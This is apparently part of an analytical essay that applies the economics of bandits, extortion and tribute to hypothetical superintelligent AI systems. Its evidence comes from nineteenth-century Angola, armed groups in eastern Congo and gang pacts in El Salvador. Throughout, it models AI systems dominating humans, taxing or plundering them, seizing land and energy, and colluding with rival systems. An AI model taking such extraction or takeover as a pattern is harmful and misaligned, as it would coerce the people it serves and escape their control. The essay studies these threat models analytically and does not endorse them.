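If I is 30 and E is 50, the system needs a discount factor of at least 0.6. With a factor of 0.8, credit is worth 40 and the system pays. With a factor of 0.5, credit is worth 25, so the system goes elsewhere and people remain at subsistence.

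*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) developed this model to explain trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled from the coast of Angola to inland villages for ivory, rubber and beeswax. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns, and could rob a village and leave before anyone caught them. Villagers responded by keeping little in stock. They left the rubber in the forest until a caravan had paid for it, and took payment in goods such as tobacco and alcohol, which they could use up before the caravan returned. By the end of the century, exports from the remote interior through Angola were worth close to $4 million a year.

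The evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders themselves, so it covers the caravans' view more fully than the villagers'. It does show that credit stopped working where caravans could seize cattle, or people as slaves. A village could leave rubber unharvested, but it had no similar way to withhold these. In the numerical example, suppose a caravan could seize 40 from such a village. Credit would then have to be worth at least 40 to the caravan, which takes a discount factor of at least 0.8, so a caravan with a discount factor of 0.7 would rob the village. Leeson found that vulnerable villages charged caravans tribute before trading with them. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 would value credit at 45, so it would pay up to 5 in tribute for the chance to trade. Tribute from patient caravans helped cover the losses from impatient ones.

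The timing also fits. Travellers rarely mentioned advance payment to producers in the first half of the century, when the slave trade was more important, but often did after Angola banned it in 1836 and trade shifted towards ivory, rubber and wax.

For an AI system, land, power stations and computer chips are more like cattle than like unharvested rubber. They already exist, so their owners cannot protect them by declining to produce them. Credit protects only future work, and only if the system cannot force people to do it. Thompson considers enslavement, and argues that a patient slave owner would provide food, healthcare and education whenever doing so raised the total it could extract. That gives the owner a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but enslaved people cannot refuse to work, and the credit argument depends on their being able to refuse.

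Thompson writes that people are worse off facing a one-time raider than facing a permanent ruler. In his payoffs, however, people who receive payment in advance do as well as they would in ordinary trade, while people who pay tax only lose. This is because he gives people under a permanent ruler no choices. Presumably, they could also produce for subsistence and ask for payment in advance. If that works against a raider, it should give people some bargaining power against a ruler, whether or not the ruler has rivals.

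### What the rivals contribute

The condition for restraint, d(S − s) ≥ S − T, is the same for a system with rivals as for a monopolist, so any benefit from competition has to come from changes in the payoffs. The most plausible change is a lower s, the amount left to steal later. People who can leave may take their output away as well as losing the motivation to produce, so a system with rivals probably has less to steal later. If s is 10 with rivals and 30 without, a system with a discount factor of 0.8 skims when people can leave and plunders when they can't. But Thompson does not derive these values, so he assumes the advantage of rivalry.

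The number of rivals does not appear in the condition either. The skim T is an input, and nothing in the equations lowers it when another system arrives, whereas in Cournot's model each new seller lowers the price.

One can ask how far competition could push it down. Solving the condition for T gives

T ≥ S − d(S − s).

With S = 100, s = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the skim must be at least 19. A system that promised to take only 15 would do better by stealing everything, so moving there would be a mistake. Adding a sixth or seventh rival would not change this minimum, but making movement easier would. If people could take everything with them, s would be zero and the minimum would fall to 10. Competition might therefore reduce the skim, but only to a minimum that depends on how patient the systems are and how easily people can move.

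People also need somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes in a footnote that the rival takes less from them, perhaps because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent, or has a comparative advantage in stealing. If it took just as much, people would gain nothing by moving, so their threat to leave would not be credible.

He could perhaps have derived this rather than assumed it. A patient rival has its own reason to skim from newcomers rather than plunder them, provided that they can move on again. But the protection would then depend on expectations. If people expect every system to plunder them, they have no reason to move, and a system that doesn't expect to lose people has less reason to hold back. Either skimming everywhere or plunder everywhere could therefore sustain itself.

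A larger assumption is that the systems cannot take from each other. Rivals that fight over territory, as in the contest models, may not keep it long enough to benefit from restraint. Suppose a system has a discount factor of 0.8 and a one-in-five chance each period of losing its area to a rival. It should value next period's income at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of today's. That is below the 0.67 needed to make restraint worthwhile, so it plunders. Thompson gives the example of a world with many superhuman systems, each with a tenuous claim to what people hold, to show how the one-time setting might arise. By his account, more rivals could therefore move people from a setting where being able to leave protects them to the one he considers bleakest.

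Whether people can leave depends on what they would have to take with them. Leeson points out that refusing to deal with a strong party is an effective punishment if that party stays in one place and the weak can move away. In west central Africa, the strong parties were mobile caravans and the weak were villagers who stayed put, so the villagers had to rely on credit. AI systems may be more like caravans than lords, because software can run in several countries at once. Farms, mines and houses can't be moved, so miners who flee a system that steals zinc have to leave the ore behind.

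The best support for rivalry here comes from Leeson's history rather than Thompson's equations. A caravan with a monopoly could have pushed payments down to little more than subsistence. Leeson found no evidence that caravans formed a cartel, and one traveller complained that villagers had so much cloth that they refused to sell or asked more than he could afford. Caravans that had paid in advance also had a reason to protect their debtors from other caravans, since a robbed village could not repay. One traveller's complaint is weak evidence, but it describes armed buyers facing high prices from people they could often have robbed, which is close to what the market analogy predicts.

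### Whether people would have anything worth taxing

Skimming, taxation and credit all depend on people producing something the system wants. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each party does the work that takes it away from the least valuable alternative. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc and far better at interstellar engineering. Its time would be worth more in engineering, so it would gain by leaving the mining to people and taxing them.

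The economist David Ricardo developed the principle of comparative advantage to explain trade between countries. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Ricardo's result compares trade with being left alone, and so assumes that each side can refuse. If England had conquered Portugal, its ruler would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently, but the Portuguese would have gained only as much as the ruler allowed. This objection weakens Thompson's argument less than it weakens the case for expecting ordinary trade with superintelligence, because Thompson needs the system to want people working, and the conqueror in the post wants that too.

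Even if a system wants people to work, it may not keep them alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people can live on what their labour earns. If a miner produces zinc worth 5 and needs food worth 8, a system that wanted only zinc would lose 3 by feeding the miner.

It also matters whether the system can get the same thing elsewhere with fewer resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses the example of selling a cookie to a billionaire for $77. The billionaire might well value the cookie at more than that, but won't pay $77 if someone else sells cookies for less. A superintelligence that could build mining machines would likewise compare a miner with the machines.

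Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about how this comparison would turn out. One compared human workers to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 of ingredients, and whose help could be worth less than nothing after supervision and mistakes. Another replied that it depends on what else the system could be doing, which might be so valuable that even poor help would be worth having. That reply is strongest if the system is short of attention, but a system that can copy itself may instead be short of energy and materials, which people also use.

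The same point follows from the condition for restraint. Suppose that after taking everything, the system uses the land and energy itself and earns 60 per period. Then s is 60 and T is 40, so stealing yields more today and in every later period. Restraint would require a discount factor of 60/40, or 1.5, which is impossible. Thompson's case for patience works only if people and their resources together bring in more than the resources alone.

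Horses were once in a similar position. Matthew Lowenstein's *The Obsolescence of the Horse* describes how early industrialization increased the demand for them, since railways carried more goods and horses were still needed for the short journeys at either end. Later, tractors and trucks could do nearly everything a horse could. By Lowenstein's figures, the number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at more than 25 million around 1920 and fell to about 3 million by 1970. People were fond of horses, but not enough to keep setting aside huge amounts of land to feed them.

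Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, concludes that neither trade nor competition between superintelligences is likely to protect people from a fate similar to that of the horses. The example suggests that competition can make things worse. Many rival farmers owned the horses, and a farmer who kept feeding animals that cost more than their work was worth would have had higher costs than the neighbours. Unlike horses, people can negotiate and organize, but this helps them only while they have something to withhold.

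Thompson argues that systems that need nothing from people would have little reason to steal, but might cause harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay these systems to pollute less, and would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse.

Willingness to pay does not help people who have nothing the system wants. If they do have something, paying the system to reduce harm gives it a reason to threaten more. *Comparative advantage and AI* makes the related point that the best offer to people without leverage might be a painless death in return for not fighting back.

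Thompson assumes that self-sufficient systems are indifferent to what people own, and so doesn't consider a system that has no use for human work but wants people's land and energy. To such a system, people would matter only because they hold those resources.

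## Armed groups that tax villages in eastern Congo

Thompson's argument that even a dominant system would leave people something comes from Mancur Olson's theory of the stationary bandit. Armed groups have taxed villagers in eastern Congo for decades, and it is one of the few places where researchers have tested that theory village by village. One group lost its territory within months, so researchers could compare how it treated the same villages before and after the loss.

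### Why a settled bandit takes a smaller share

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s. Most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits like White Wolf, whose army he defeated, even though warlords taxed people year after year and roving bandits robbed them once and left.

Olson's explanation is that a roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit would take anything left behind, so people produce very little. A bandit who can keep the others out does better by taking a fixed share.

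The share of output that brings a bandit the most revenue depends on how much villagers cut production in response. Suppose they produce 100 units when nobody taxes them and 100(1 − t)^a when a bandit takes a share t, where a measures how strongly they respond to the tax. The bandit's revenue is 100t(1 − t)^a, which is highest at t = 1/(1 + a).

| a | Best tax rate | Output | Bandit's revenue | Villagers keep |
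| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 57.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33% | 44.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 |

Villagers keep more when they respond more strongly to the tax. If the strength of their response, a, is close to zero, the best rate for the armed group is close to 100 percent. This is the case for land, because taxing it does not reduce the amount of it.

A stationary bandit also gains from making people more productive. One that takes a third of output will pay for patrols or roads as long as each unit spent raises output by at least three units. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call this an "encompassing" stake in the territory. They also proved that a ruling majority that earns its own income in the market takes less than an autocrat. In Olson's example, the last dollar of tax at a one-third rate costs society three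 dollars of income. The autocrat loses one dollar of tax revenue from that drop in income, so he breaks even. A majority that earns a third of society's income also loses a dollar in earnings, so it prefers a lower rate.

All this depends on the bandit expecting to stay. Olson points out that a ruler with a short horizon gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield in the time remaining. If an ox is worth 100 and adds 15 a year to tax revenue, then, ignoring interest, a ruler gains by seizing it if he expects to last five years but not if he expects to last ten.

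Olson argues that a secure autocrat still extracts as much as possible, so this restraint is not kindness. He thinks the kings of France and Spain did this. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. The comparison still allows for harm to the ruler's subjects, since ranchers also slaughter their cattle.

### Coltan, gold and where armed groups settled

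Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied when armed groups become stationary bandits. His team reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites in the provinces of North and South Kivu from 1995 onward. The surveyors spent a week in each village, working with local experts and interviewing six to eight households in private. The data rely on memory, but people tend to remember such attacks and taxes fairly well.

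The study uses two changes in world prices that armed groups in Kivu could hardly have caused. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off speculation in coltan, an ore used in electronics. The price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram and collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset, and by 2012 it cost up to six times as much as before.

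Miners can hide gold more easily than coltan. A gold miner finds at most about ten grams a day and can swallow it, while porters carry coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms.

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed each load on the road out, and protected the site. This happened mainly near airstrips, from which traders fly coltan out. When gold became more valuable, groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. There they sold permits to work in the mines, taxed the food market, and built up an administration to collect taxes. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation, protection and settled control at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index of protection and settled control in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

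When people hid their output, the armed groups instead taxed things that were easier to see, such as people and market stalls. An AI system that could monitor most payments would find something to tax even more easily.

Settling was also violent. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas. This fits the contest models, in which a more valuable prize attracts more fighting. There were also traces of ordinary competition. The NDC-R, an armed group that controlled 108 villages, charged businesses a 10 percent tax on turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's.

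### Whether villagers gained

Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive because of the bride price) and new arrivals. Compared with villages that had no stationary bandit, welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units that taxed illegally on their own account. Welfare under armed groups with foreign ties did not differ significantly from welfare in villages without a stationary bandit.

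Armed groups may choose villages that are already doing well, so he also used a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups leave for reasons unrelated to conditions in any particular village. By this estimate, militia control raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, while control by the main foreign-backed group again brought no reliable gain.

His explanation, that militias and the army cared more about the population, is plausible but does not fit the details very well. Village militias had the closest ties to the people they ruled, and 93 percent of their members shared the village chief's ethnicity. Yet the gains came from the larger regional militias, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20 percent of cases. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that village militias were too weak to protect anyone and that outside groups had set some of them up. Strength may therefore have mattered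 as much as goodwill.

The foreign-backed groups are probably the closest comparison to the AI case, since they had power over the villagers and few ties to them. They had settled and they taxed regularly, but villagers were no better off on average than people with no stationary bandit.

### What rebels did when they could no longer tax

The price shocks do not isolate the effect of the bandit's time horizon, because a richer village is worth more to tax but also attracts more rivals. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) examines a case in which the horizon changed abruptly.

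By 2009, a rebel group called the FDLR controlled most of Basile, a remote district of South Kivu. Its founders included soldiers and militia members who had carried out the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The group was notorious for its brutality elsewhere, but in Basile it ran courts and collected about $65 a year from each household through head taxes, tolls and market fees. Only 6 percent of its villages suffered an attack by any armed group in a given year, half the rate elsewhere.

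In March 2009, 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 UN troops began Kimia II, an operation against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The government launched it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile probably did not cause it. The FDLR withdrew into the nearby forest, and the army took over most of the villages without protecting them properly. The FDLR could no longer collect taxes but could still enter the villages at night.

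Henn and colleagues compared the villages that the FDLR had controlled in 2008 with other villages, before and after the Kimia II operation. The operation raised the yearly chance of an FDLR attack by 24 percentage points, from 7 percent. (In the paper's text this is a rise to 24 percent, but in its regression table it is a rise of 24 points.) Attacks by other armed groups did not increase.

Theft accounted for about 90 percent of the rise. Attempts to reconquer villages did not increase, and attacks meant as punishment rose only slightly. The rebels disproportionately raided richer households, which they identified through informers. In interviews, 22 former FDLR members described 51 attacks, 42 of them for plunder.

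The sums show why the rebels had previously held back from raiding. An average raid brought in about $5,465, while taxing a village yielded about $17,900 a year, or $1,490 a month. If a raid ended all later taxation, a group that expected to stay for more than 3.7 months would do better to tax. If a raid only halved later taxes, the threshold would be about 7.3 months. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State* (2021), quotes a former fighter on groups that choose plunder: "it is because they know they cannot stay."

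Another possibility is that the fighters stole because they had become poor. Henn and colleagues argue against this because poverty should have led to more attacks everywhere, but attacks rose only in villages where the FDLR had only infrequent chances to take things. This test is not decisive, since the rebels had few regularly taxed villages left, and poverty may have contributed.

The results for villagers were mixed. Total yearly payments per household to armed men, including stolen goods, fell by about $24, from about $67. State officials now unofficially collected most of the remaining tax. But the share of villages with abductions in a given year rose by 23 percentage points, from 6 percent, and the share with rapes rose by 12 points, from 4 percent. The increase in attacks lasted four to five years.

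### Negotiating instead

Henn and colleagues compared Kimia II with the Sun City agreement, the 2003 peace deal that also appears in the welfare estimates. The deal offered several rebel groups places in the national army in return for their territory. Within three years, those groups went from controlling about 90 percent of the affected villages to less than 10 percent. The share of affected villages that experienced violence fell from 30 percent to less than 10 percent.

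The drawbacks of the deal appeared later, as new armed groups multiplied, former rebels kept their own chains of command inside the army, and some mutinied and took their weapons with them. Henn and colleagues suggest that others learned from the deal that rebellion could earn them a government job, though the evidence for this is mostly timing. The agreement also involved different groups in a different period from Kimia II, so the two are only roughly comparable. The comparison does fit a wider pattern in Africa since the 1990s, where rebel violence against civilians tended to rise after governments retook territory by force but not after peace agreements.

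The government in effect bought out some of the bandits, but many continued to tax villagers in army uniform. Similarly, if a third party relies on rival AI systems to settle their disputes peacefully, the systems might still tax it after they settle.

### What a contested border removes

Armed groups' restraint in Congo depended on whether they could observe output or people, whether their control was secure, and whether their victims' future production was worth protecting. A contested border between rival powers mainly removes secure control, since villagers' work is as visible as before and may be just as productive in future.

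A rough calculation from the Congo figures suggests that armed groups could tolerate quite a lot of insecurity before plunder became more profitable than taxation. If a rival has a one-in-ten chance each month of taking the village, the current holder can expect about ten months of taxes, worth $14,900, and should leave the village intact. If the chance is one in three, the holder can expect only about $4,470, which is less than it would get from a raid.

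AI systems might tolerate much less risk. A raid in Congo was worth only about $20 per household, partly because fighters had to carry off what they stole, often in under an hour. A system that could seize bank balances, land and power stations would gain far more from a single seizure. If plunder were worth ten times as much, the holder would refrain only if it expected to collect about three years of taxes, and even the one-in-ten risk would be too high.

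Villagers at a border may also have to pay both sides. *Conflict, taxation, and development* notes that armed groups can add their own taxes to the state's, so civilians pay more in total.

Rivals can secure their tenure by dividing territory between them, as gangs did in El Salvador. Olson thought a balance of power could produce several small autocracies, each secure in its own territory. If the rivals' supporters were too mixed for the land to be divided, the rivals might share power instead, as he believed happened in England after 1689. This is a hopeful precedent for several AI powers, but the bargain was between groups that could fight. Others gained the vote later, partly because they could make it hard to keep excluding them.

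### The case against secure rulers

Secure rulers can still do great harm, so Kimia II does not show that people should want predators to feel secure. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones, because Olson assumes they roughly maximize profit. Its counterexamples are Stalin and Mao, who each ruled for decades while famines killed millions of the people whose work supported the state. Olson acknowledged that most of the harm autocrats do comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory.

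*Beyond Greed* criticizes policy analysts for assuming that armed groups tax only to raise revenue. A group that taxes partly to make people submit may keep taxing at a rate that reduces its own income.

Rulers can also gain power over time. Henn, Marchais and Mugaruka (2024) found that armed groups often govern through village chiefs, who persuade people to accept the groups' rule, and that the groups then expand their taxes. In Sánchez de la Sierra's data, stationary bandits ran propaganda campaigns in 41 percent of cases and replaced the traditional chief in 55 percent. People respond less to taxes from a ruler they accept, so that ruler can tax more. In the earlier example, this corresponds to a lower a.

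The violence after Kimia II eventually ended too. By 2015, the army had gained firm control of Basile, the rebels had left for other provinces, and households were still less likely to pay taxes than before the operation. In the long run, villagers may have gained from losing their stationary bandit, though they suffered terribly in the first five years. That gain depended on a stronger power eventually establishing order and taking less than the rebels had, and people living between rival AI systems could not count on either.

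## A pact between extorting gangs in El Salvador

Villagers in Congo suffered when an armed group lost its hold on their territory, but when rival gangs in El Salvador made their territories more secure by agreeing to stop fighting over them, a company they extorted had to pay more. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2025) measured the increase from the company's own records. The study is an unusually direct test of whether a cartel is worse for a third party than competition when the rivals make their money from threats instead of sales.

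### A cartel with its own committee

The two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, got most of their income from extortion. They had been at war since 1989 and fought largely over which businesses each could extort. In 2015, El Salvador had the highest murder rate in the world, at 103 per 100,000 people.

On 26 March 2016, the gangs' leaders unexpectedly told their members to stop killing rivals and to stay out of rival territory. InSight Crime's *Gangs Find Common Ground in El Salvador Crackdown* (2016) describes a committee of 12 that settled disputes, with six from MS-13 and three from each of Barrio 18's two factions. Earlier that month, members of one faction had massacred 11 people without orders. The other gangs demanded that the faction make amends, and its representative said that this meant killing the men responsible. The gangs could therefore punish breaches without a court, and press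 reports suggest that the pact was still holding in 2019.

Government pressure helped bring the gangs together. According to InSight Crime, their leaders had concluded that they could not keep confronting the state head-on, and ending their street battles with each other was part of the change in strategy. People who threatened several AI powers at once might give those powers a similar reason to cooperate.

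### The distributor's records

The company, which Brown and colleagues do not name, is a large wholesaler of consumer goods and medicines. Its trucks supplied about 36,000 shops and pharmacies. Before delivering in gang territory, drivers stopped to meet a gang representative and phoned the company's security team, which confirmed the payment amount with the gang and recorded it. Between March 2012 and March 2019, the team recorded 51,576 payments, ranging from $0.50 to $140 and averaging about $8. The company paid about $16 a day for each truck that was extorted, roughly half the daily cost of the driver.

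Each gang had exclusive control of its own territory, so the company could not choose which gang to pay. It could usually drive through an area without paying if it made no delivery there, unlike a truck that has to pay a series of tolls along a road.

Before the pact, the company paid more in places where the gangs competed. This does not show that rivalry raises extortion, because gangs fight hardest over the places with the most to extort. Brown and colleagues therefore compared how payments changed after the pact in municipalities where the gangs had competed and in municipalities that one gang already dominated, where the pact should have made little difference.

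They separated the two groups using police records of which gang had committed each murder in the previous three years. They squared each gang's share of a municipality's gang murders and added the squares. The resulting score is 0.5 if the gangs killed equally often and 1 if one gang did all the killing. The comparison group was the quarter of municipalities with the highest scores. The method assumes that payments in both groups would have followed the same trend without the pact, as they had in the months before it.

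### Fewer killings and higher payments

El Salvador averaged 22 murders a day in the first three months of 2016 and 11 a day in the next three. The legislature had approved harsh new measures against the gangs on 1 April, and the government and the gangs both claimed credit. But gang killings fell mainly in municipalities where the gangs had competed, and changed little where one gang was already in control. This suggests that the pact caused much of the drop.

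In the main estimate, the pact raised the company's extortion payments by 22.5 percent. Versions with tighter controls for differences between delivery routes give 23 and 30 percent, and Brown and colleagues summarize the increase as 20 to 25 percent. Payments rose by 35 percent in the more developed half of municipalities, measured by brightness at night, and did not change significantly in the rest. The gangs asked for more each time but did not collect more often.

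The result holds under many checks. Moving the cutoff between competitive and uncompetitive municipalities gives increases of 18 to 30 percent. Measuring competition by where imprisoned gang members had lived gives 24 to 29 percent, and using much smaller districts gives 17 to 22 percent. The estimate hardly changes after accounting for a police programme that began at about the same time. Household incomes did not rise measurably, so the gangs were not simply taking a share of higher incomes brought by peace.

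A second study of the pact, Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer's *Gangs, Truce and their Effects on Firms* (2023), found different effects using a survey that followed about 3,000 small businesses from 2015 to 2019. The amount that gangs demanded from them did not change. Businesses with fewer than ten workers became 6 percentage points less likely to pay when a gang asked, and 10 points more likely to have their property damaged. These businesses also cut their workforce by an estimated 2 percent. Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer suggest that the pact made death threats less believable, so more owners refused to pay and gangs punished them with vandalism instead.

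The distributor's records are more precise than owners' survey answers, but they cover only one company, which had a professional security team and regular dealings with the gangs. Small shops may have had more room to refuse. In *Against the Odds*, Bergmann, Bull and Gude drew on 103 interviews, mostly with small businesses in and around San Salvador, and also question the usual view that extorted businesses are passive victims. Neither study of the pact found that businesses gained from peace between the gangs.

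### Who paid the higher tribute

The company passed the cost on to shops. On deliveries closest to where it paid extortion, its margin (the gap between what it paid for goods and what it charged shops) rose by 11.6 percent, or nearly a dollar for every additional dollar of extortion. Margins rose most on staple foods, which people keep buying when prices go up, so poorer households probably bore a large share of the cost.

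Brown and colleagues also found that pharmacies in the affected municipalities raised medicine prices by about 8 percent. Hospital visits for chronic illnesses that these medicines control, such as diabetes, rose by about 9 percent. Total hospital visits did not change significantly, which fits the explanation that some patients could no longer afford their medicine.

The increase in extortion seems too small to explain the whole 8 percent. The company's margin averaged about 16 percent of what it charged, so raising it by 11.6 percent would add only about 2 percent to a shop's costs. Medicines may carry higher margins than other goods, and pharmacies may have added their own markup. Gangs may also have extorted more from pharmacies directly, though health officials said this was much less common than extorting their suppliers.

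### Why a pact raises extortion in the model

Brown and colleagues propose that the pact raised extortion because fighting gets in the way of collecting. A war with its neighbours occupies some of a gang's limited number of members and makes collecting more dangerous. The pact can't have worked in the way that a cartel of bakers raises the price of bread, because the distributor never had a choice of gang.

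In their model, the distributor is the only seller of a good and has no costs apart from extortion. Suppose that customers buy 3 − 15p units at a price p. If a gang demands e for each unit sold, the distributor earns the most by charging

p = 0.1 + e/2,

and it then sells (3 − 15e)/2 units.

Two gangs divide the territory. Each gang controls a share equal to ½ + √h − √h′, where h is its own violence and h′ is its rival's. It collects e on every unit sold in its share. Violence and extortion together cost the gang h × e × k, where k is the strength of police enforcement and equals 1 in this example. Raising e therefore costs a gang more when it is more violent.

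If the gangs are equally violent, each controls half the territory and earns

e(3 − 15e)/4 − he.

This is highest when e = 0.1 − 2h/15, so the more the gangs fight, the less they demand. Each gang also increases its fighting until a little more territory is no longer worth the extra fighting, which happens when √h = (3 − 15e)/4. Both conditions hold when h is 0.25 and e is 0.067. If the gangs agree to keep to their own halves, h is zero and each demands 0.10, the same as a gang with no rival.

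| | No gangs | Competing gangs | Colluding gangs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence by each gang | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Extortion per unit | 0 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| Price to customers | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.15 |
| Units sold | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Distributor's profit | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.0375 |
| Each gang's profit before fixed cost | – | 0.017 | 0.0375 |

The pact more than doubles the gangs' profits, but most of the gain comes from ending the fighting. Competing gangs collect 0.067 between them and spend half of it on fighting. Colluding gangs collect 0.075, only about 0.008 more. The distributor and its customers together lose about five times that increase, because the higher price also reduces sales.

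The price is so high because of double marginalization, in which separate monopolists along one chain each add a markup. The gang adds its charge and the distributor adds a markup on top, so customers pay 0.15. A single monopolist controlling the whole chain would charge 0.10.

The model gets some details wrong. It predicts that the distributor will pass on half of any increase in extortion, but the company passed on nearly all of it. It also predicts lower sales, but the company's deliveries did not measurably fall, probably because it had long-standing contracts with shops.

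A gang that knew more about its victim could avoid the double markup. In a 2020 version of the paper, Brown and colleagues point out that a pact would not affect prices if the gangs charged a fixed fee equal to the distributor's whole profit. In the example, the fee would be 0.15 and customers would pay 0.10 whether or not the gangs were at peace. The real gangs rarely looked inside the trucks, and they charged only 0.04 percent more for a delivery worth 1 percent more. An AI system that could read a company's accounts might come much closer to the fixed fee. This would be better for customers, but the company's owners would lose all their profit.

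The pact could also be self-enforcing in this model. A gang that launches a surprise attack on a peaceful rival earns about 0.052 in that period instead of 0.0375, but if the attack ends the peace permanently, it earns only 0.017 in every later period. Attacking is therefore unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.42. Two Cournot sellers who fix prices need a discount factor of at least about 0.53, so the gangs can sustain their agreement with less patience.

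### If fighting does not get in the way of collecting

The prediction of higher extortion depends entirely on how the model treats costs. If fighting used up resources but made collecting no harder, a given amount of violence would cost the same whatever the gang demanded. Each gang would then demand 0.10 in both war and peace, because that rate brings in the most money from any territory it holds. The pact would end the violence without changing extortion or prices.

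There is some direct evidence that fighting interferes with extortion. Brown and colleagues call this a key assumption in the 2020 version and mention a school that, unlike its surroundings, escaped extortion because it stood in disputed territory. After the pact, arrests for gang-related threats increased but arrests for other threats did not. Payments rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only after about four months, as one would expect if the gangs needed time to move people from fighting to collecting.

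According to reporting translated by InSight Crime, a gang spokesman instead predicted that extortion "could double or triple" if the gangs went back to war, because they would have to pay for guns and bullets. This reasoning is wrong for a gang that already charges the most profitable rate, since needing more money does not help it collect more. It could be right for a gang that normally holds back, for example to avoid provoking the police. The distributor's records suggest that the distraction of war mattered more than the need for money, at least for that company.

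Rival AI systems may not face the same trade-off. A gang member guarding a border can't also be stopping trucks, but a system that can copy itself might do both. Software that collects payments remotely would also be in less danger from the fighting than a teenager on a street corner. If so, people would suffer the violence of rivalry and still pay as much tribute. The trade-off would return if computing power were scarce and the systems needed most of it to fight each other.

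Even where the trade-off holds, a pact is only one way to discourage fighting. If police enforcement in the example doubles (k = 2), the competing gangs' violence falls from 0.25 to about 0.04, but their demands rise from 0.067 to 0.088. Outsiders who deterred predators from fighting each other, without making extortion harder, would get part of the same result as the pact.

War between the Salvadoran gangs reduced what they could collect, whereas the rebels in Congo became more predatory when they lost secure control. The gangs were never as insecure as the rebels became. They controlled their own streets throughout, so the war gave them no reason to take everything at once, and Brown and colleagues report that they generally preferred regular payments to violence that would keep trucks from coming back. Rivalry may therefore lower tribute while it is mild enough for each side to expect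 to stay, and lead to plunder once they no longer expect to.

### Lives against tribute

The pact reduced killing, as Buchanan's argument for monopoly in "bads" would suggest, but it probably also raised extortion payments. Whether it was good for Salvadorans depends on how one weighs these two effects. Brown and colleagues estimate that the cost of higher extortion offset a sizable part of the benefit from fewer murders, and possibly all of it.

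A rough calculation suggests that the increase in extortion payments alone would not outweigh the benefit of fewer murders. El Salvador had about 18 murders a day in 2015 and 11 a day just after the pact, a difference of roughly 2,500 deaths a year. Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer cite an estimate that businesses paid $786 million in extortion in 2014. A 20 percent increase across the country would be about $157 million a year, or about $60,000 for each death avoided. If the pact caused only a third of the drop in murders, the figure would still be under $200,000. The case against the pact therefore depends heavily on its indirect effects, especially higher prices and worse health, which are harder to trace to the gangs.

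A truce can also lead to more killing overall if it breaks down. The government brokered an earlier truce in 2012 by offering imprisoned gang leaders better treatment, but later withdrew its concessions. *Killing as Capital* (Jones and Lloyd, 2025) estimates that this truce prevented 1,130 murders while in force and another 551 while the government gradually abandoned it. It estimates that after the truce collapsed completely, there were 2,250 more murders than there would otherwise have been, for a net increase of 569. Jones and Lloyd attribute the later increase to the gangs having learned that killing could make the government negotiate again. The gangs made the 2016 pact without the government, so it gave them less reason to believe this.

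It also matters whose lives a pact saves. The 2016 pact mainly reduced violence between the gangs, so many of the people it saved were probably gang members, while shopkeepers, patients and other customers paid the higher tribute. A third party that counted only its own losses would have less reason to welcome such a peace than someone looking only at the murder rate would expect. With AI systems, people could easily have more to gain from a pact than the systems do. Systems with backups in many places might survive a war that destroyed the power grids and farms people depend on, so people might be better off under a cartel, even one that took considerably more from them.

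## A chain of roadside tolls in Aceh

Brown and colleagues found that the size of the Salvadoran distributor's payments did not vary with the number of payments elsewhere on a route. A truck on a long road through several predators' territories, however, has to pay every one of them to arrive, so its driver might be better off if the predators merged.

A distinction from Shleifer and Vishny's *Corruption* (1993) explains why. Officials who take bribes are substitutes if paying one is enough, as when any of several clerks can issue the same passport. They are complements if the payer needs all of them, as when a builder needs permits from several offices. The rival systems in Thompson's model are substitutes because people can choose between them by moving.

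Sellers of substitutes undercut each other. *14.770*, Olken's MIT lecture on corruption, gives the example of illegal logging in Indonesia, where a district head can allow logging in return for a bribe. The number of districts nearly doubled between 2000 and 2008, so loggers had more officials to choose from. Each extra district in a province led to roughly 4 percent more deforestation at first and 8 percent more over about three years, by which time wood prices had fallen by about 3 percent. Cournot's model predicts an increase in logging of about 3.5 percent, which is close to the early estimate but less than half the later one. The data don't include the bribes themselves, but falling bribes would explain both the extra logging and the lower wood prices. Competition between predators helps the people who pay them, but it can hurt others. Here it helped loggers and hurt anyone who depended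 on the forest.

### Adding up the tolls

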